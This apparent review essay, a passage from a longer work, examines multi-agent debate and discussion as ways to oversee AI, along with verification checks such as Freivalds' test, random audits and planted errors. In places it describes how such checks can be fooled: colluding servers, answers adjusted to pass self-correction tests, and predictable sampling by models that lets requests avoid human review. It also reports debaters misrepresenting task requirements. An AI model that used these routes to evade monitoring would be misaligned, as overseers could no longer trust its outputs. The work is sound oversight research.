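Researchers use the name "multi-agent debate" for two different procedures. One is debate before a judge, as Irving and colleagues proposed. The other is multi-agent discussion, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and usually take a vote. A discussion has no judge, and no model is rewarded for exposing a mistake. Discussion can fail because models give up right answers to agree with the others, and debate can fail because the judge picks the wrong debater, so evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the other.

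### Debates before a judge

Early results depended on whether the judge could see everything the debaters saw. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read, and found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*). Kenton and colleagues found that when nothing was hidden, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly (*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*). Experiments that hide a text test whether a judge can learn what the debaters know, but not what happens when neither debater knows the answer.

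Carro and colleagues ran their own experiment without hiding any information. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each copy defended its assigned statement in three turns of at most 100 words. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate, as a baseline, and again afterwards. Other judges questioned a single consultant, a copy that argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true.

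Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below half because the experiment was balanced so that about half of the judges held a false belief about the general topic. The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, so the debates moved people towards the truth. But the percentages fit groups of only 92 and 80 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is reliably better than chance or than the consultant group's 48.8%.

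Results for AI judges were mixed. This table covers judges that had no instructions to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Gemma, a small model, scored below chance after the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that most of the AI judges already knew the facts from their training, so debate helped them little. They also suggest, more tentatively, that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters.

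An extra rule required each copy to follow a general line of argument that fitted its assigned side, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise come to argue for the same position in different words.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, used debate to find errors in 420 answers by GPT-4, about 62% of which contained an error. One debater argued that the answer had an error and the other that it had none. They scored each method from 0 to 100 with F2, which combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that are real, and gives more weight to the former. GPT-4o-mini working alone scored 82.2. The score was 61.2 when two copies of it debated and a third copy judged, and 53.2 when the judge was Mistral-7B, a weaker model.

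In the transcripts of competitive debates, debaters misrepresented the requirements of the task and made overconfident claims. Chen and colleagues explain the poor results with a simple game. If the judge ignores the debaters, neither gains by offering real evidence, and if neither offers any, the judge is right to ignore them. They prove that competition can't guarantee an improvement over having no debate. But this is a worst case, and it is less worrying when the judge can check a statement, because a debater who is right then gains by presenting the truth.

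Their alternative is a collaborative debate, in which each model still starts from an assigned side but looks for what the other has missed and concedes valid points. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini scored 80.9 this way, much better than in competition but slightly below one copy alone. Chen and colleagues also prove that collaboration does at least as well as competition, but the proof defines collaborative debaters as having the goal of informing the judge, which the designer of a safety procedure can't take for granted.

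*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared competition and collaboration between different models. One pair of experts was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which saw the same questions as the experts. Jiang and colleagues drew on three sets of very hard multiple-choice questions and kept the 620 cases in which exactly one expert in a pair was right.

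| Procedure | Right answers, averaged over all conditions |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate, with each expert defending its first answer | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both experts, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution, in which experts may change their answers | 62.1% |
| Always taking the answer of Claude or Kimi, the stronger experts | 64.6% |

The debates gave these judges no useful help in choosing between answers. Judges were much more accurate with debate than alone, but the debaters had already narrowed the choice to two answers, one of them right, and a coin toss would pick the right one half the time. On average, judges did better reading separate arguments than reading a debate.

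In disagreement resolution, the experts look for the specific point where their arguments diverge, and each then decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. This method outperformed debate in 10 of 12 conditions. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The judge's accuracy implies that in more than a third of cases the expert that started with the right answer gave it up, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap.

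All three teams used existing models without training them to debate, so their results don't settle whether such training would produce the honest play that the debate theorems require.

### Discussion among models

Agreement traps are the main problem with multi-agent discussion, where agreement is the aim. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier evidence. One comparison of discussion with simple voting found that most of the benefit came from the vote over the models' first answers rather than the exchange that followed, and that longer discussions often lowered accuracy. Another comparison found that discussion did no better than a vote among the same number of independent answers from one model.

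Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested groups of ten copies of the same small model on hard maths and knowledge questions, repeating the test with three different models. Three rounds of discussion used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as letting each copy correct its own work alone, and were no more accurate. Copies adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. On up to 32.3% of questions, the final vote rejected a right answer that at least one copy had already given.

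Models that disagree at first can end up agreeing on a wrong answer. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) found that, of 1,963 questions on which models initially disagreed, 469 (23.9%) ended in a unanimous wrong answer after three rounds of debate. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) also found that groups of three models agreed on wrong answers more often when they discussed a question than when each reflected alone.

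In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), panels of models voted on a set of candidates and at first agreed unanimously on only 25% of them. One round of discussion removed so much of the disagreement that a later verifier could no longer improve the panels' decisions. A referee who relies on disagreement between servers to detect errors would have the same difficulty if the servers had talked first, so a customer should collect and record their answers before any discussion.

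*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that prompts promising each model a reward for a correct answer did not make the models less likely to abandon correct answers. In many cases, the models did so more often. A promise in a prompt is much weaker than a reward in training, though, so this doesn't show that the rewards in debate training would fail.

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), groups of models discussing logic puzzles seldom overturned a wrong majority, but doing so raised accuracy more than any other kind of change. Overturning a wrong majority requires at least one model to find the right answer and hold on to it.

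### Same-model and mixed groups on equal terms

A fair test of whether mixing models helps has to compare teams that use the same compute and whose models have the same average accuracy. If a team that includes a stronger model beats a team of weak copies, the stronger model may be the only reason.

One pair in Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, comes close to meeting both conditions. The two models had almost the same F2 score when working alone, and a debate between them took the same form as one between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini judged every debate in this table.

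| Procedure | Two copies of GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Each model alone | 82.2 | 82.2 and 81.7 |
| Competitive debate | 61.2 | 56.4 |
| Collaborative debate | 80.9 | 86.3 |

Mixing the models raised the score by about five points in collaborative debate but not in competitive debate. The score of 56.4 comes from a single run. Over ten runs with more random sampling, the mixed pair averaged 62.1 in competitive debate, roughly the same as copies of the same model. The choice of judge mattered far more, since the same two models scored 80.2 in competitive debate when Llama was the judge.

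The collaborative result is harder to interpret because the two models debate only if their first answers differ, and copies of one model differ less often. If the same rule applied to the copies, they may have debated very few of the answers. Still, the mixed pair also beat a vote among 14 answers from either model that used about the same number of tokens, so extra computation doesn't explain its advantage.

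*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) comes closest to a fair test of discussion. It covers 230 mixed teams of three small models, each of which discussed a question for three rounds. It compared discussion with a vote among nine separate answers from the same models in the same proportions, so both methods generated nine answers. Discussion did not beat the vote. Teams made up entirely of strong models were right 93.7% of the time, medium teams 87.0% and weak teams 75.6%, with mixed teams in between. Drawing members from more model families brought no benefit once their strength was taken into account.

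Other results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that most mixed groups scored between the worst and the best same-model groups. *PACE* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which each call went at random to either GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B. Mixed groups always beat the average of the two same-model groups. They also beat the better one under three methods of discussion, but lost to it under another. Even beating the average is useful to a customer who doesn't know which model is better, since a mixture avoids the worst choice.

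The main opposing evidence comes from *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), where two agents with different models and personas outperformed 16 identical agents. This held for both voting and discussion, so it is stronger evidence for diversity than for discussion. The personas and any difference in strength between the models may also have contributed.

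Pavlíček and colleagues varied which model filled each role in a procedure that checks a factual claim against a fixed packet of evidence. Two proposers quote passages as supporting or refuting the claim. An auditor reads each quotation without seeing which way the proposer classified it, and a program derives a verdict from the findings that the auditor confirms. If the auditor confirms too little for a verdict, the procedure can fall back on the verdict that a single model reached by reading the packet.

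In a test on 300 claims, Qwen 3.5 9B was right on 186 when it read each packet once, on 196 when it read each packet five times and took a majority vote, and on 195 when it filled every role in the procedure, with its single reading as the fallback. The vote and the procedure used about the same amount of compute, so dividing the work into roles improved accuracy no more than repeating it did.

They then had the larger Qwen 3.5 27B propose quotations and compared two auditors, another copy of the same model and Gemma 4 31B, from a different developer. Among the verdicts on claims that Qwen 27B had misjudged on its own, 24 of 52 were still wrong with the copy as auditor, and 32 of 59 with Gemma. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that an auditor from another company catches more mistakes. The two models made very similar mistakes. There were 124 claims that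 both models misjudged when working alone, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

Auditing by the smaller Qwen 9B raised Qwen 27B's accuracy by ten percentage points, compared with about seven for either of the other auditors, even though the two Qwen models belong to the same family. Qwen 27B often gave no verdict when the evidence was slightly incomplete, whereas Qwen 9B gave one more often. A customer choosing a second model should therefore measure how its errors differ from the first model's instead of relying on the developer's name. The result comes from one set of claims and a handful of arrangements, and the best arrangement only matched Qwen 9B's accuracy in a single reading.

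Mixing models may matter more among judges. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate after reading it. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels drawn from several models, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In panels of three copies, a lone judge with the right answer was more likely to give it up than a lone judge with the wrong answer was to correct it. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern. But the judges in mixed panels also had different personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the prompts.

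### Questions that every copy gets wrong

These experiments provide little evidence about the case in which no debater starts with the truth. Carro and colleagues always assigned the true statement to one debater. Jiang and colleagues discarded every question that both experts got wrong. In Chen and colleagues' collaborative format, two models that give the same wrong answer never debate it, just as two servers with matching hashes never reach the referee. All three designs make sense for studying disagreement, but they exclude the questions where the assumption of one honest prover is most likely to fail.

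A direct test would ask one model each question ten times in separate conversations and keep the questions it never got right. New copies of the model would then debate those questions, and the experimenter would count how often the judge chose the correct answer. None of these experiments with judged debates measured that rate.

The closest figures come from other procedures. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), only 3 of 83 unanimously wrong teams recovered after a round of discussion, but the experimenters had induced the errors and there was no judge. Totals in *From Debate to Decision* imply that 117 groups were unanimously wrong both before and after discussion. Calculating a recovery rate would also require the number of groups that began unanimously wrong and ended up right.

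Pavlíček and colleagues' results are more encouraging. With Qwen 27B in every role, the procedure correctly judged 28 of the 144 claims that the same model had failed to judge correctly in a single reading, and failed on eight that the model had judged correctly. So one model in different roles can correct some of its own errors. But a single wrong reading doesn't mean that every copy would be wrong, and in 113 of the 144 cases the model had declined to decide when it should have given a verdict, which is easier to correct than a false belief.

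The proposed test would need controls. A model that gets a question right 10% of the time has a 35% chance of missing it ten times in a row, so it would answer some of the selected questions correctly on the next attempt without any debate. The experimenter should therefore also collect fresh answers from single copies. The judge should also answer alone, because a judge who guesses between two assigned answers will be right half the time.

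Faulty answer keys are another danger. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the key is wrong on 20 of them, and the model reliably gives the true answer to those 20 but a wrong answer to 50 others. The selection would then contain 70 questions, and the model would be right on 29% of them. Someone would have to check the answers by hand before drawing conclusions from the debates.

The experimenter should also run debates on questions that every copy gets right, because debate can mislead the judge on them. Suppose the copies are all right on 900 questions and all wrong on 100. If debate corrected 20% of the wrong answers but misled the judge on 5% of the right ones, it would fix 20 errors and create 45. Debate might still be worthwhile for a developer who used it only on answers they already suspected were wrong.

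The experimenter should run each debate twice, once letting the copies choose their own answers and once assigning them opposing ones. If the judge does better only with assigned answers, the copies can defend the truth but won't look for it on their own. Repeating both versions with a second, equally accurate model and the same amount of compute would show how much a different set of weights adds.

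Part of such a test could use existing data. Carro and colleagues' data are public, so anyone could ask Claude Opus 4.5 about the 100 pairs of statements without a debate and examine the ones it gets wrong. There may be very few, since several weaker judges were right on more than 85% before reading anything. The questions that Jiang and colleagues discarded because both experts were wrong would probably be more useful, since they come from tests hard enough that even strong models make mistakes.

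## Checks that do not depend on disagreement

Refereed delegation and differential fuzzing both miss a mistake that every server or program makes, because they check only where results differ. Other methods test the answer itself, so it doesn't matter how many servers gave it.

### Freivalds' test

Suppose all the servers use a library with a bug that makes 4 × 8 come out as 33. A customer asks them to multiply the matrices $A$ and $B$, and they all return $C$:

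$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom right entry should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that can catch such an error without recomputing the product. The referee picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If $C$ is right, the two always match. In this example, $r$ can be any of four vectors.

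| $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | match |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | match |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | differ |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | differ |

Half of the vectors expose the error, and at least half do for any wrong product, whatever its size. Suppose an entry in column $j$ of $C$ is wrong. With the rest of $r$ fixed, switching $r_j$ from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in that entry's row by the size of the error, so the results can't match for both values of $r_j$. Each repetition with a new random vector therefore at least halves the chance of missing the error, and after 20 repetitions the chance is below one in a million. For two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, 20 repetitions take at most six billion multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes a trillion.

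This guarantee covers every wrong matrix, whether it came from a shared bug, a faulty chip design or collusion. But the servers must commit to $C$ before the referee picks $r$. If they knew that $r$ would be (1, 1), they could return 44 and 49 in the bottom row, which add up to the right total of 93. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) uses the test on matrix products from an untrusted GPU and freezes the claimed result before drawing a secret random vector.

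The referee also needs correct arithmetic. If it used the same faulty library, it would get 51 for the vector (0, 1) and see a match. For (1, 1) it would multiply 4 by 15 instead of by 8, get 93, and still detect the error. Only one of the four vectors would then expose the error, rather than two, and 20 repetitions would miss it 0.3% of the time. Detecting it at all is partly luck, because a library that returned zero for every multiplication would pass every time.

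### Verifying a language model's matrix products

When a language model generates text, it mostly multiplies a fixed matrix of weights, $M$, by one vector at a time. Freivalds' test saves no work, because multiplying $M$ by a random vector takes as much work as the original calculation.

Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, get round this by using random vectors that consist almost entirely of zeros, so that the customer's computer checks only a few positions. On its own, this would be a weak test. If the result had 10,000 entries and the customer checked 100 at random, a single wrong entry would escape 99% of the time. They therefore apply an error-correcting code, which turns the result into a longer list in which changing even one original entry changes a sizeable share of the list. If any error affects at least a share $\delta$ of the list, the customer checks $t$ positions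 and the arithmetic uses a finite field (numbers modulo a prime, for example) with $|\mathbb{F}|$ elements, a wrong result passes with probability at most

$$(1-\delta)^t + \frac{1}{|\mathbb{F}|-1}.$$

For example, with $\delta = 0.2$, $t = 100$ and a field of two billion elements, the bound is less than one in a billion. Repeating the check lowers it further. The bound holds even if the server has unlimited computing power. The customer needs an encoded copy of $M$, but somebody can prepare it once for everyone, and anyone can verify it because the weights and the code are public.

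The customer's computer does the other operations, such as attention. The matrix products use whole numbers, so rounding can't cause false alarms. Converting three large models to this form changed their perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by at most 0.2%.

With Maverick, a laptop and a desktop generated text from Qwen3-32B between 81 and 270 times faster than they could by running the model themselves. With Llama 4, a 400-billion-parameter model that neither machine could run on its own, the laptop generated 7 to 15 tokens per second and the desktop 24 to 33. Merbaum and colleagues report that FlashProve, Anthropic's cryptographic proof system, takes 58.8 seconds to prove a single token of the same model and about 21 seconds to verify the proof. Maverick's main drawback is that the encoded matrices take up storage on the customer's machine.

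*SLIP-SEC* (2025) also checks a neural network's matrix products one layer at a time, using random vectors that the customer has multiplied by the weights in advance. With $L$ layers and $k$ random vectors for each, a wrong result passes the checks with probability at most $L/|\mathbb{F}|^k$.

Neither protocol assumes that any server is honest. But if a model mistakes 91 for a prime and counts 26 primes up to 100, both protocols will still verify every matrix product behind that answer.

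### Programs that check and correct themselves

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) introduced a more general approach, in which a small checker tests a program's answer to a particular input and may run the program on other inputs to do so. Division is simple to check, because multiplying the quotient by the divisor should give back the original number. The flawed Pentium's answer of 1.33374, multiplied by 3,145,727, falls about 250 short of 4,195,835. A customer could have caught this error even if every server and the referee had the same chip, because the flaw affected division and not multiplication. *Reflections on the Pentium division bug* (Blum and Wasserman, 1996) proposed building such checks into hardware and software.

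The Pentium gave wrong answers only for rare inputs. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium bug*, counted 1,738 affected pairs of single-precision numbers. When errors are rare, a customer can sometimes get the right answer from the faulty program itself. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld developed this method, called self-correction. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains it using a program that computes remainders.

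Suppose every server runs the same program for finding the remainder after division by 7. It accepts numbers from 0 to 7,167 and is wrong on 1% of them, including 1,000, for which it returns 5 instead of 6. The customer picks a random number in that range, say 345, and asks for the remainders of 345 and 655, which add up to 1,000. The program returns 2 and 4, and these add up to 6. (If the random number is above 1,000, the customer adds 7,168 to the difference. That leaves the remainder unchanged, because 7,168 is a multiple of 7.)

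Each of the two numbers, taken separately, is equally likely to be any value in the range, so the program gets both right at least 98% of the time. If the customer repeats this with five random splits and takes the most common result, the chance of a wrong answer is below one in 10,000, even though every server is wrong when asked about 1,000 directly.

The customer still has to find out whether the program is right on most inputs. One test adds the program's remainders for two random numbers, modulo 7, and compares the result with its remainder for their sum. A program that always returned 0 would pass, so a second test checks that adding 1 to a number adds 1 to its remainder (with 6 going back to 0). Neither test needs a correct answer from another source. Warmbrand warns against testing the program with a second program, which may repeat its mistakes. The tester has to run faster than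 any correct program for the same function could, so it must work differently.

Self-correction assumes that the program always gives the same answer to the same input, but a dishonest server that saw both requests could adjust its answers to make them add up to 5. The function also needs a suitable identity, like the one for adding remainders. For decades experts had to find these identities by hand. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, automated the search and found identities for 64 of 80 functions. These include the first known identity for the sigmoid, which many neural networks apply to their intermediate values, but this is still far from an identity for a whole language model.

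### Random audits of agreed answers

When there is no identity to use, the customer can compare a random sample of the agreed answers with the truth. If a fraction $q$ of the answers are wrong, $m$ audits miss every error with probability

$$(1-q)^m.$$

If 1% of the answers are wrong, 300 random audits miss every error about 5% of the time, and 459 miss every error about 1% of the time. These figures are the same for ten thousand answers as for a million. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, uses random sampling in this way to check that an untrusted company still has a customer's stored data, without retrieving all of it.

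Audits usually miss rare errors. If one answer in a million is wrong, 300 audits will miss it 99.97% of the time. Maverick avoids this problem because its code spreads one error over many positions, but answers to unrelated questions lack the structure for this. Three hundred clean audits are good evidence that fewer than 1% of the answers are wrong, but they give little information about any particular answer outside the sample.

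The selection also has to be unpredictable, and language models are bad at choosing unpredictably. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked four models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review at random. In one test with 1,008 requests, GPT-6 Sol selected 17, all of them among the 18 requests whose identification numbers fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range. Anyone who could choose their own number could therefore avoid review. In an earlier test of the same size, Gemini 3.8 Flash selected none. When each request came with a random number, all four models followed it almost perfectly. It is safest for trusted code to draw the sample after the servers have committed to their answers.

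Audits limited to uncertain answers, which models give inconsistently, would miss many of the errors that models share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that GPT-4.1 and the Claude models were confident in the wrong answers they shared, with average confidence scores of about 0.85 and 0.78 out of 1.

### The auditor's source of truth

An auditor needs a source of correct answers that doesn't share the servers' error. Processor screening uses calculations with known answers, and the learner in Canetti and colleagues' refereed learning looks up one true value. A customer who checks a language model's answers against another copy of the model may get the same error from both.

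*Anchor and Check* (2026) found that when a model's first answer was wrong, a second answer from the same model repeated the mistake 41% to 77% of the time, depending on the task. If a customer audited 300 answers this way and 1% of answers were wrong, the chance of catching no errors would be between 17% and 50%, compared with 5% if second answers never repeated a mistake. More audits would help only with errors that the model doesn't always repeat.

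A different model repeated the mistakes less often, but it also agreed with fewer of the right answers (67% to 97%, compared with 83% to 98% for the same model). Using a different model would therefore mean more false alarms to investigate.

Copies can still be useful auditors. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), separate copies of Fable 5 reviewed an analysis by a model from the same family. They disproved one of its central claims and found a bug in the program that extracted its data. The researchers still warn that models from the same family may overlook the same violations, and they repeated two of the main analyses with GLM-5.2, a model from a different developer.

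An answer key can be wrong too. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined a test with 1,500 questions about images. On 134 of them, every model that gave a usable answer chose the same option, and the key listed a different one. The key may be wrong, but the models may also share a mistake. When two models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% by chance. Someone has to look at the image to find out whether the key or the models are right.

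The audit questions should also be new to the model, because it may have memorised published answers and be wrong about everything else. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, proves that if a model may have trained on the test questions, its answers to them reveal its accuracy only when a few distinct questions make up nearly all of its use. A transit company's chatbot might meet this condition, since so many passengers ask what a monthly pass costs. Otherwise the auditor needs new questions, and for some functions self-correction lets the auditor use them without already having the answers.

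### Testable answers and judgements

Formal proofs are the easiest of a model's answers to audit, because a proof checker, which can be a small program, can confirm that each step follows from the ones before. Two copies of a model may both answer that 91 is prime, but neither can write a proof of it that a correct checker will accept. The checker does not check whether the formal statement matches the customer's question, so a mistake in translating the question into formal language can still go undetected.

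Predictions about experiments are slower and more expensive to test, and a wrong theory may still predict a few results correctly. But the result of an experiment doesn't depend on the models' answers, as long as the instruments work.

A program can pass its tests and still be wrong. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied statistical programs that ran normally but made false assumptions about the data, such as underestimating how often extreme values occur. On a benchmark of 200 programs with 14 kinds of fault, ordinary unit tests found none of the faults. Checking the programs' calibration (whether the probabilities they give match how often things happen) found 62% to 78% of them without using a correct program for comparison. Language models given the unit-test results repaired fewer programs than models given no feedback, because the passing results wrongly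 suggested that the programs were correct.

Many questions people would like to settle by debate have no such test, such as whether a research plan is promising or a safety argument is convincing. A judge can sometimes find a testable claim inside a judgement, such as the date England changed calendars, but weighing the claims against each other is still a judgement. Comparing the model's answers to related questions may reveal a contradiction, but a false belief can be consistent, just as a program that always returns 0 gives consistent remainders.

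### Planted errors

Researchers can also test the debate by planting errors. They take answers they know to be right, put errors into some of them, and count how many of those errors the debate exposes. They should include unaltered answers too, because a critic whose reward depends on winning may invent faults. If the debaters point out the planted errors and the judge ignores them, the judge is the weak point. If the debaters miss even planted errors, they will probably do no better with errors they believe themselves.

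Good results on planted errors are harder to interpret, because planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Suppose a debate exposes 40 of 50 planted errors and also eight natural errors, meaning ones that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally easy to find, there were about ten natural errors, and two remain. But if the debate exposes only a tenth of natural errors, there were about 80, and 72 remain.

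There is reason to expect a gap of this kind. In the *Self-Correction Bench* experiments, models rarely caught errors they had made and left uncorrected, even when Tsui presented those errors as someone else's. Planting an error in Alice's answer doesn't change what the model believes, so Bob may see at once that it is wrong, whereas in a natural shared error he believes the same thing as Alice.

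A closer imitation would be to train the model on documents that contain a false claim, so that every copy believes it, and then have the copies debate the claim. This test may still be too easy, because the false claim could conflict with much else the model has learned, while a common misconception may fit in well. The most realistic test cases are natural errors that audits have already found. Researchers can save every agreed answer that an audit shows to be wrong, then have new copies of the model debate those questions, whose right answers are already known.
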